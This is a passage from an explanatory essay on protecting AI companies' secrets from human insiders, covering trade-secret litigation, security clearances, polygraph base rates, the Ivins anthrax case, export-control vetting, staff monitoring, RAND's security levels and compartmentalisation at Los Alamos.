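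Courts in some states will sometimes stop a person from taking a new job if it would be almost impossible to do the job without using a former employer's secrets. California's courts have rejected this approach because it would amount to a non-compete clause that the employee never agreed to. Federal trade-secret law also requires courts to have evidence that a person is likely to misuse a secret, and not merely that the person knows it, before they restrict that person's employment.

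#### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, violating a state computer-access law and committing fraud. Li had joined in early 2024 as one of about twenty engineers working on the company's Grok model, with broad access to the company's confidential information.

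According to The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets*, xAI alleged that the engineer, Li, sold about $7 million of company shares and copied confidential files on the day the last of the money became available. It said he resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI. The company also claimed that he then signed a false statement that he had returned its property and deleted any copies, and that he later admitted taking files and trying to conceal it. Li did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

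Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order. But he worried that complying with parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

xAI sued OpenAI separately in September 2025 and lost. On 15 June 2026 the judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the case for good. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have done so, as Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. xAI had pointed to OpenAI's questions about Li's past projects, but Lin regarded them as a routine part of hiring. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, she worried that a different ruling could expose employers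 to liability whenever they asked candidates about their previous work. Her decision did not settle xAI's claims against Li himself.

Even a company with a stronger case could have trouble proving that a rival used its secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* asks how anyone could show that a particular file or method shaped a rival's model, especially before the rival has to hand over internal records. Digital records may show that someone copied a file. But if a new employee only mentioned an idea in a meeting, there may be no record, and the rival can say it found the idea independently.

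### How common each motive is

The best-known data on motives come from the US Defense Department's Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which has collected cases of espionage by Americans dating back to 1947. One of its studies, Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), compared people who began spying after 1990 with those who began earlier. The later group was more likely to have foreign ties and to spy out of divided loyalties. Two thirds of them had volunteered, and 80 percent received no payment.

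A rise in the share of unpaid spies doesn't necessarily mean that money had become less important as a motive. Someone can spy for money and receive none, for example if the first "foreign agent" they approach is an undercover FBI officer. Better policing could therefore increase that share without any change in motives. The data also cover only espionage, so they can't show how often people leak by accident or take knowledge to an ordinary competitor.

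A larger problem is that researchers can study only known spies. If 100 people spy for money and 100 out of conviction, investigators might catch 60 of the first group because of their bank records but only 20 of the second. Three quarters of the known cases would then involve money, although the two motives are equally common. Hall was nearly left out of the known cases in this way.

Investigators' priorities can distort the numbers too. The first Trump administration's China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, led to a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, according to The Wire China. If authorities look harder at one group, they tend to find more offenders in it, even if its members are no more likely to offend than anyone else. They may also be quicker to see disloyalty in an ambiguous case. A researcher who classified Ding as a spy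 for China based on the jury's verdict in January 2026 would have had to change the entry by the end of August.

Bunn and Sagan collected security failures for the lessons they offered, so we can't use their guide to estimate how common each motive is either. They report that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. This is a good reason to take insiders seriously, but it leaves out thefts that nobody has solved or noticed. Nuclear material can also be weighed and counted, whereas an employer may never find out that a former employee has passed on an idea.

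## Vetting people before they get access

Motives like those of Fuchs or Khan are hard to see in advance, and an employer has to decide whom to trust before anyone has done anything wrong. The US government has long vetted people who handle state secrets, nuclear weapons and deadly pathogens. AI companies can borrow from all three vetting systems, which differ a good deal in their criteria and in who decides.

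### Security clearances

In the United States, people can apply for a security clearance only if a government agency, or a company doing classified work for one, sponsors them for a job that needs it. OpenAI's job advertisement *Personnel Security Specialist* describes a team that makes sure employees have the clearances they need for classified programmes. Most work on commercial AI models is unclassified and needs no clearance.

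The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, which covers ten years of addresses and jobs, as well as foreign relatives and contacts, travel, debts, drug use, arrests and some kinds of mental illness. A deliberate lie on the form is a crime. Investigators, most of whom work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, then check the answers against police, credit and employment records. For a top secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as neighbours and colleagues.

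An official called an adjudicator reads the file and decides, using the thirteen guidelines of a 2017 directive known as SEAD-4. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, preference for another country, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, money, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, past handling of protected information, outside activities and misuse of computers. Each guideline lists facts that raise or reduce concern. Unpaid debts count against an applicant because someone short of money may be easier to bribe, but they count for less if a divorce or illness caused them and the applicant is paying them off. A close relative abroad is a concern if a foreign government could use that person to pressure the applicant, which depends partly on the country.

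Adjudicators should weigh the whole person, but they must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security, even though this means turning away some loyal people. Rejected applicants can usually learn the reasons and appeal within the government. They have little chance of winning in court, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance.

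Investigators used to review people with top secret clearances every five years and those with secret clearances every ten, so an arrest could go unnoticed for years. Continuous vetting has largely replaced these reviews. Computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records, and an official looks into anything they turn up. This only catches problems that appear in the records, and it would have found almost nothing on Theodore Hall, who took no payment for the atomic bomb secrets he gave away.

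### Reliability programmes for nuclear staff

A loyal person can still be unfit to handle a nuclear weapon, for example because of heavy drinking or a breakdown. The US Energy Department's Human Reliability Program therefore adds checks for staff with access to nuclear weapons or bomb material, who must already hold a high-level clearance. Every year a supervisor reviews their conduct, medical staff assess their physical and mental health, and security officials recheck their file. They also face random drug and alcohol tests. A department manager considers all the results and decides whether to certify them for another year.

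Staff in the programme have to report worrying behaviour, including their own. A supervisor with a concern can take someone off sensitive work immediately, before anyone has established what is wrong. The armed forces run a similar Personnel Reliability Program, in which a unit's commander usually makes the decision. Removal can be temporary and doesn't have to imply misconduct, since a course of strong medication may be reason enough. This should make it easier to admit a problem, although anyone who fears for their career still has a reason to keep quiet.

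### The FBI check on pathogen researchers

Since 2003, scientists in the United States have needed an FBI security risk assessment before they can work with listed pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax. A scientist submits fingerprints and a form, and the FBI searches its databases for grounds for exclusion set by Congress. These include a serious criminal charge or conviction, unlawful drug use, a past commitment to a mental institution, a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces and suspected links to terrorism. The law also excludes nationals of countries on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, which does not include China, unless they are permanent residents.

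The FBI passes its findings to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture, which refuses access or grants it for up to three years. This check is much less thorough than a security clearance. Nobody has to interview the scientist's colleagues or ask about debts, so someone with a serious grievance and no record will pass. For the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, a 2012 rule also required laboratories to judge whether staff are suitable, both before they get access and afterwards.

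### Searching for rare offenders

All of these systems look for a few dangerous people among many harmless ones, and the numbers make that difficult. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) worked through those numbers for the polygraph, or lie detector, which the Energy Department used to screen staff at its laboratories. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying.

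The Council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed the test was more accurate than the research supports and calculated the results for two settings. In the sensitive setting, fairly weak signs of deception are enough to fail someone, while the strict setting requires stronger signs.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
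| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Chance that someone who failed is a spy | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |
| Chance that someone who passed is a spy | About 1 in 4,200 | About 1 in 1,250 |

An employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy before the test, and passing it at the strict setting barely changes that chance. The strict setting classifies more than 99.5 percent of people correctly, but a test that passed everybody would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

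If *b* is the share of spies in the workforce, *s* the share of spies who fail the test and *f* the share of innocent people who fail it, then the chance that someone who failed is a spy is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). With the sensitive setting, *s* is 0.8, *f* is 0.16 and *b* is 0.001, which gives about 0.5 percent. Catching every spy would raise this only to about 0.6 percent if the test still wrongly failed as many innocent people. The chance is low mainly because there are so many false alarms. With 8 of the 10 spies caught, half of the people who failed would be spies only if the test wrongly failed just 8 of the 9,990 innocent people.

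This calculation applies equally to polygraphs, psychological questionnaires, and software that scores job applicants for suspicious foreign ties. Saxena's *Google, OpenAI Scrutinise Staff Amid Fear of China Spying* describes one such system, from Strider Technologies, which uses data on foreign agencies' methods to flag people for further screening. A customer can't tell what a flag means without knowing how often the system flags innocent people.

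Polygraph screening is probably less accurate in practice than the table suggests. All 57 studies that the Council used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes in a laboratory. A screening question about a whole career may not have as clear an answer as a question about whether someone took a file home yesterday. The Council found no good theory or evidence for polygraph examiners' claim that laboratory studies underestimate the test's accuracy because real suspects have more at stake. A trained spy may also know how to beat the test. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraphs while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

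The Council did see some use for polygraph screening. If people believe it works, it may deter them from applying for a sensitive job or breaking the rules, and it may draw confessions from those who have broken them. But the same belief can make managers careless about other precautions. The Council concluded that if agencies screen with polygraphs at all, a failed test should lead only to a fuller investigation, never to dismissal by itself. In medicine, a weak screening test is tolerable if a better one can follow it. The Council pointed out that no such second test exists for spies, so each failed test requires a slow investigation.

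A weak test is more useful when there is already reason for suspicion. If investigators know that one of twenty people leaked a document, each person who failed the test at the same sensitive setting would have about a 1 in 5 chance of being the culprit. An employer can also keep the work manageable by limiting close checks to a few posts. If 25 people can copy a model's weights, the sensitive setting would wrongly flag about four of them. Each flag would be as unreliable as before, but a company can investigate four people carefully and fairly.

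Checking plain facts doesn't require any prediction. An invented degree or a hidden second job is grounds for refusal whether or not the applicant would ever have leaked. Such checks are cheap and worth doing, but they won't catch a spy whose CV is accurate.

### Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to US news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher who had worked at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland since 1980 and had helped the bureau with its early analysis of the spores. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

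The evidence was circumstantial and partly disputed. The FBI traced the spores to a flask that Ivins controlled, but other people also had access to the material. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the letters' anthrax came from. Some of Ivins's colleagues also doubted that he could have made the powder unnoticed. If the FBI is right, a cleared scientist at a defensive laboratory carried out the worst biological attack in modern American history. Whether or not he did, the case shows what the checks of the time failed to find out about someone with access to anthrax.

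A federal judge allowed a panel of psychiatrists and other specialists to read Ivins's sealed psychiatric records. Its report, *The Amerithrax Case* (2011), described a long history of obsession, stalking and burglary that began before the Army hired him. He had been fixated on a sorority since a member turned him down for a date. He broke into its houses to steal its secret papers and harassed a former member for years. In 2000 he told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman, but his colleagues mostly thought he was eccentric and harmless.

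The panel concluded that this history would have disqualified Ivins from a secret clearance had the Army known of it. It also found that his medical records contained enough of the history for officials to have discovered it if they had followed up. On this account, officials failed to properly apply guidelines that were strict enough. Ivins went on working with anthrax until late 2007, four years after reforms made the FBI check compulsory.

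These findings call for caution because the panel never met Ivins, its chairman had long been a consultant to the FBI, and it reviewed the case after the bureau had named Ivins as the killer. Signs that look obvious in his file may also appear in the files of many people who never hurt anyone. This is especially true of psychiatric treatment, which is common and a poor predictor of violence. Burglary and stalking are much rarer and are better warning signs. An employer that punishes people for seeing a psychiatrist will also discourage others from seeing one. SEAD-4 therefore forbids adjudicators to hold counselling by itself against an applicant.

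After Ivins's death, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether everyone who works with listed pathogens should go through something like the nuclear reliability programmes. In May 2009 the board advised against it. It found too little evidence that such programmes prevent insider attacks to justify the burden on laboratories, and it worried that intrusive checks would drive scientists out of research needed for vaccines and treatments. It preferred to strengthen existing checks and encourage a culture in which staff look out for one another and report serious concerns.

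The board's advice and the panel's report conflict less than they seem to. The panel showed that officials had overlooked specific, alarming facts about one man. The board doubted that a national programme could identify the next person like him among thousands of biologists, which is the problem shown in the polygraph table. The 2012 rule was a compromise that required suitability checks only for work on the most dangerous agents.

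### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

No comparable government scheme covers people who work on unreleased AI models, and for years companies chose their own checks. PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns* relayed a June 2024 Financial Times report that Google and OpenAI were screening staff and applicants more closely. Two years later, the US government intervened through export law.

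Under that law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. This is called a deemed export. If an engineer from India reads a controlled design in an office in San Francisco, the employer has exported the design to India and may need a licence. Lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons under the rule.

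On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company could not screen its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the use of export controls on AI models, and on access to them, as unprecedented.

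Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This stated reason had little to do with staff, but the order treated a foreign employee whom the company had checked and worked with for years the same as an unknown customer abroad. Any foreign staff who tested the models for dangerous abilities or repaired their safeguards also lost access.

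The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after about two weeks of negotiation. Just Security points out that this decision applies only to those two models, and the government could send a similar letter about any future model from any company. It also cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, until industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order.

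A week before the letter, the same administration had offered AI companies help with vetting. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to set up security partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", but agencies don't have to offer it. The memorandum doesn't specify who would be checked, against what standard, or whether an employee could challenge the result.

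### Technology control plans and graded vetting

Arms manufacturers, chip companies and universities have had to comply with the deemed-export rule for decades. They do so using a technology control plan, a set of written procedures for who may access controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and regular self-assessment.

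Just Security recommends that AI companies adopt these plans but add a record of what staff ask powerful internal models and the answers they get. In most industries, controlled information sits in files, so a company can record who opened them. A powerful internal model can produce controlled information in answer to a question, even if no file contains it.

Just Security also proposes three levels of vetting. For most employees, a company would only confirm their immigration status and check their names against government lists. People who query unreleased models or run weapons and cyber evaluations would have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, with a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and criteria adapted from SEAD-4.

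US arms-export rules offer a model for vetting the middle group. They allow some transfers of military technology to an organisation's foreign staff if it screens them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, continuing contact with government agents or business ties. Nationality alone does not rule anyone out, so the organisation needs evidence about the individual. However, an engineer who visits her parents in Shanghai every year will still face more questions than one whose parents live in Ohio.

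Even a well-run vetting plan would exclude some people. An employer may need a licence for each foreign employee who will see controlled technology, and must keep that person away from the work while the application is pending. Exceptions cover nationals of some partner countries but not Chinese nationals. If a model's output counts as military technical data, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Because nobody can be sure what a model will produce, Just Security expects that companies would have to exclude Chinese nationals from certain evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. Safety teams would lose some qualified researchers from the tests where expertise matters most.

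The grading makes sense given the polygraph arithmetic, since it limits the most intrusive and error-prone checks to a small group. It works less well for insights that can leak in conversation, because an engineer in the lightest tier may know one without ever touching the weights. A company that grades people only by their access to files and systems would miss this risk.

### What California law allows

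Most leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates background reports. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone's character or way of life must tell that person what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. These rules protect people from losing a job over a mistake or rumour they never get to see.

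They also complicate counterintelligence checks. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the act can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates should not see a counterintelligence assessment. A spy who read one would learn what investigators knew and perhaps how they found out.

Just Security suggests that federal agencies could hold the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. Or Congress could override the state's procedures for a narrow set of AI jobs. Either change would leave some employees worse off than applicants for a clearance, who can usually learn why they failed and appeal. A researcher might lose access because of a database record that belongs to someone with the same name, and never find out why. Any such scheme would need an independent official who could see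 the evidence and hear the employee's side.

### After the OpenAI arrest

On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi citizen. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* that he often communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI startup in Saudi Arabia. A court filing alleges that he used an internal AI tool to look up which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Mint reported that his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and stressed that he is charged with illegal recording, not with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government.

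The case has strengthened calls for scrutiny of foreign staff. Mint's *AI national security threat* quotes Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, who says that AI companies have far fewer federal safeguards than other industries. But the same article notes that Alfozan was a lawful permanent resident, so the deemed-export rule would not have applied to him. A review of foreign contacts when OpenAI hired him might have found the Saudi connection if it already existed, but only repeated checks could have found it if it began later. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers instead saw a need for tighter control over what employees can access.

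Congress has one proposal that deals directly with vetting. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act on 29 September. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, the bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million, if they or the developer of the model they use had spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years. These companies would have to report their policies on vetting and insider threats with each bid and confirm them every 90 days. The Pentagon would learn how companies vet people, but the bill wouldn't set a minimum standard. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new one, in which Democrats control both chambers.

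The partnerships in NSPM-11 were due in early October. At the end of November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, were still urging Washington to treat the security of U.S. AI companies as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision.

Vetting ordinary employees wouldn't stop a foreign agency from targeting a senior executive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, acknowledged in November an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia's board reportedly opened an investigation into whether a foreign agency had targeted him. The suspicion alone doesn't establish that he passed on any secrets.

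### Nationality

People who want tighter limits on foreign staff are mostly concerned about China. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and the government can pressure researchers' relatives who still live in China. A security analyst quoted by Saxena said people with ties to certain countries may be open to exploitation even if they don't want to harm their employer. On this view, strict limits protect such researchers as well as the company, because a foreign intelligence service has no reason to threaten the family of someone who knows nothing useful.

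Similar worries apply to government research. In June 2026 the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee asked the Energy Department to curb Chinese nationals' access to its national laboratories. IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) gives the department's figure of more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in the 2025 financial year. The figure shows how often they had access to the laboratories, but not whether they saw sensitive work or how many took anything.

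But American AI research depends heavily on people from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that, in 2023, roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated in another country. Many of them have probably since become citizens or permanent residents, so an export rule would affect a smaller share. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China. If American companies turn these people away, some will work for competitors in China, taking their tacit knowledge with them.

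The China Initiative shows how a focus on one country can go wrong. The Justice Department began it in November 2018 and won some convictions for stealing trade secrets. But many of the cases against academics concerned undisclosed Chinese jobs or funding and did not allege theft. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021 after a jury failed to agree. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, because they decided they could not prove it. One of the best-known convictions was of Charles Lieber, an American-born chemist at Harvard, for lying about his Chinese ties.

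The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he believed genuine security concerns had driven the prosecutions, but that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias against people with Chinese roots. In a later survey of scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, Yu Xie and colleagues found that many felt unsafe and had thought about leaving. People who were already worried may have been more likely to answer, but even a smaller effect would matter to a field that recruits so many scientists of Chinese descent.

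Suspicion can also distort polygraph results. The National Research Council found evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react to a polygraph in ways that look like deception. Chinese researchers who feel under suspicion might therefore fail more often than others, even when telling the truth.

Nationality by itself reveals little about who is a spy. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, of whom 3,000 are foreign nationals, and that 6 of its 10 spies are among those 3,000. A foreign employee is then 3.5 times as likely to be a spy as a citizen. Banning foreign nationals would still exclude 2,994 innocent people to remove 6 spies, or 499 for each spy, and would leave the other 4 in place. The polygraph's sensitive setting flagged about 200 innocent people for each spy, a better ratio that the Council still considered unacceptable.

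Supporters of a ban can reply that one stolen model might do more damage than losing many good employees, and that a rule based on passports is cheap to enforce and hard to get around. This argument has some force for a few posts, such as those with direct access to the weights. It is much weaker for a whole company, where a ban would also exclude the people who find and fix dangerous flaws.

The wartime atomic project faced the same choice. A strict nationality rule would have kept out Klaus Fuchs, who was a German citizen when he joined the British project in 1941, but it would have let in Hall, who was born in New York. It would also have kept out Enrico Fermi, who was an Italian citizen when he led the team that built the first nuclear reactor in 1942.

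## Monitoring staff and dividing up knowledge

Fuchs and Hall both passed the vetting of their day, and a company with thousands of employees will probably hire someone who leaks eventually. It can limit the damage by monitoring how staff handle sensitive material and by controlling how much each person knows.

### What each measure does

An access log records who opened a file, when and from which device. It rarely stops a leak, but investigators can use it to work out what someone took. Logs are of little use unless someone examines them in time. Google held records of Linwei Ding's first uploads for more than a year before it noticed them.

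Companies use behavioural analytics to help monitor staff. The software models how each person normally behaves and raises an alert when the pattern changes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' examples include a sudden rise in the amount of data someone reads. Such alerts can expose an insider who has permission to open every file he steals, or a hacker using an employee's password.

But most people who behave unusually are not thieves, so false alarms are as much of a problem here as in polygraph screening. An engineer rushing to finish a project may look much like a thief, since both suddenly read a lot of files. If the software wrongly flags an employee on one working day in a thousand, the security team at a company with 3,000 employees who each work 250 days a year has to deal with 750 false alerts a year, or three every working day.

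Data-loss prevention software checks material as it leaves a device or network and blocks transfers that break the rules. It is best suited to stopping someone from copying files in bulk, but it might also have stopped the Samsung engineers from pasting code into ChatGPT. It works better if staff have already labelled sensitive material, and it has no effect on what people tell each other in conversation.

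A two-person rule requires at least two people for any critical task, such as copying a model's weights. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which describes baseline security practices for AI companies, recommends the rule for administrators with special powers. The second person makes it harder for a corrupt or blackmailed employee to steal something, and may also catch honest mistakes.

When someone leaves the company, its exit procedures require it to close their accounts, collect their devices and remind them of their confidentiality duties. Some high-security workplaces also search people whenever they leave a secure room. These steps protect files and equipment but can't remove what someone remembers, so they do little to reduce the risk from former employees that worried RAND's experts.

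Travel and relationship reporting is meant to reveal attempts to recruit or pressure staff. Employees tell a security team about trips to certain countries and relationships that someone could use against them. Reporting relies on employees being honest, and it gives the employer a lot of private information. But it also gives employees someone to tell if they receive a strange offer abroad.

Publication review deals with disclosures that an author doesn't recognise as sensitive. A reviewer who knows about other projects may notice that a harmless-looking detail in a blog post would let readers piece together something the company has tried to keep secret.

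### RAND's five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort these measures into five insight security levels, each designed to stop a more capable attacker than the level below. The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 4 also does everything in levels 1 to 3.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What it adds for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Ordinary computer security, but no limits on sharing between teams |
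| 2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing, security training, exit procedures and protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a malicious insider | Screening of new hires, formal compartments, behavioural analytics, spot checks and a ban on using personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state behind them | Two-person access, travel approval, relationship reporting, publication review and searches on leaving secure areas |
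| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and one of the most capable states behind them | Government clearances or an equivalent, one compartment per person, no remote work, tighter travel restrictions and possibly housing on site |

The RAND team expects levels 1 to 4 to "likely thwart" the attackers each is meant to stop, but says only that level 5, the highest, could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations that leading states mount.

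For example, one team at a hypothetical company has found a way to train models with much less computation than competitors need. A researcher on another team, which chooses the training data, wants to know how the savings depend on the data.

If the company has no restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 1 the company has secured its systems against outsiders, but any employee can still look up the recipe. At level 2 the researcher asks her manager, who contacts the other team's leader. The leader sends her a summary, because she doesn't need the recipe itself. Only habit and good judgement keep the leader from sending more.

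At level 3, the company gives each compartment a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. Someone on the recipe team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it to another compartment through a recorded channel. The monitoring system raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything before.

At level 4, two people have to approve the transfer, and the researcher's copy has a unique mark that would identify it if it leaked. Level 4 companies may also circulate slightly different versions of a sensitive recipe, so that a leaked version reveals which person or group received it. A colleague who trusted an altered version could waste expensive computing time on it.

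At level 5 the researcher doesn't know who works on the recipe. She sends her question through administrative staff who can't read the technical content. Two members of the recipe team prepare an answer, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it to her on a storage device.

From level 2 upward she gets roughly the same summary, but a follow-up question is much harder to ask at level 5. The summary contains only what the sender thinks she needs, and the experts in Collins's laser study sometimes misjudged what others needed. Strict compartments could therefore weaken a company's own research in some of the same ways they weaken a thief's.

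Level 4 also reaches well into people's private lives. The company would compare building-entry records, travel, unusual meetings and the content of staff communications. It would review staff's social media, let them work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and make people in powerful roles take holidays so that a replacement might notice any misuse. At level 5, it would limit access to people cleared by a single country, so an American company would have to exclude most of its foreign researchers from its most sensitive work.

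The RAND team's experts largely agreed on the first two levels, which cost little, and on the need for compartments. They disagreed about expensive physical protection, such as soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray radio signals. Some specialists from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it was worth the money, while most experts from intelligence agencies considered it essential against a hostile state.

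Measures that slow research or damage a company's culture were also very controversial. Experts on both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would have serious drawbacks. They disagreed about whether the protection justified those drawbacks for a particular organisation. The RAND team did not measure how much research a company would lose at each level, so its framework can't resolve that disagreement.

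### How much a smaller group helps

Suppose that 100 people know a secret and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 keep the secret for a year is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent, so the chance of a leak is about 63 percent. If only ten people know it, the chance of a leak is about 10 percent. In general, if *n* people each have a yearly chance *p* of leaking a secret, the chance that it leaks within a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

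Now suppose the company has ten secrets and divides its 100 people into ten groups, each of which knows one. The chance that at least one secret leaks is still 63 percent, because any of the 100 people might leak, but each can reveal only one secret. If leakers reveal everything they know, the company would lose an average of 6.3 secrets a year without the division and about one with it.

Dividing 100 people into ten groups of ten also reduces the number of pairs who can discuss the work from 4,950 to 450 (45 in each group), a loss of about 91 percent. Most of the lost pairs would have had nothing useful to say to each other, but nobody can tell beforehand which ones would have.

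The 1 percent figure is invented, and the assumption of independence is often wrong. A recruiter may approach several friends, or a round of redundancies may anger many people at once. If leaks cluster like this, some of them reveal a secret that has already leaked. The 63 percent figure is then too high, and dividing the staff reduces the risk by less than calculated.

Shared computer systems can undo much of the benefit of dividing up knowledge. Suppose hackers also have a 5 percent chance each year of breaking into a repository that contains all ten secrets. The chance of losing any particular secret rises from about 10 percent to about 14 percent, and the chance of losing all ten in one year rises from close to zero to 5 percent. Five managers who each know every secret would add about the same risk, even if they were as trustworthy as everyone else.

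### Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project from September 1942, called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security" in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). He wanted people to know only what their jobs required. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, most of the tens of thousands of people who helped to enrich uranium did not know what it was for.

Oppenheimer thought this rule would cripple the design of the bomb, because the physicists, chemists and explosives experts depended on one another's results. As a compromise, Groves got an isolated site with a fence, censored mail and limits on travel. Oppenheimer let the scientific staff talk fairly freely inside it and held a weekly colloquium on the whole project's progress, which Groves disliked but tolerated. In RAND's terms, Los Alamos had some of level 5's restrictions on private life, but relatively weak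 barriers between its teams.

Los Alamos's openness probably helped in the summer of 1944, when the laboratory learned that its planned design would not work with plutonium from reactors. Oppenheimer reorganised the staff around a different design within weeks, and they tested it successfully the following July. People who already understood the wider project could move to the new problem quickly. But there was no compartmentalised version of the laboratory for comparison, and its exceptional staff and almost unlimited money may also explain its success.

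The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985) that secrecy had led workers at Oak Ridge to store enriched uranium in a way that could have started a chain reaction. Nobody had told them it was dangerous. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos noticed the danger, and the laboratory sent Feynman to explain it. To make the plant safe, he had to tell its engineers things that the army had kept from them.

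Feynman's other story is about a group of young soldiers who did calculations on punched-card machines at Los Alamos. They completed three problems in nine months without knowing the purpose of the work. After he got permission to tell them about the bomb, they completed nine in three months. Feynman credited the explanation, but he had also taken over the group, and its members had improved their methods. He was also recalling these events decades later, so the ninefold increase in speed is best treated as an anecdote.

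Openness also had a drawback, since both Fuchs and Hall passed on descriptions of the plutonium bomb. A third spy, David Greenglass, an army machinist in one of the laboratory's workshops, gave the Soviet Union sketches of explosive parts, which physicists who later examined them considered crude. His narrower job probably limited what he could reveal, but so did his lack of scientific training.

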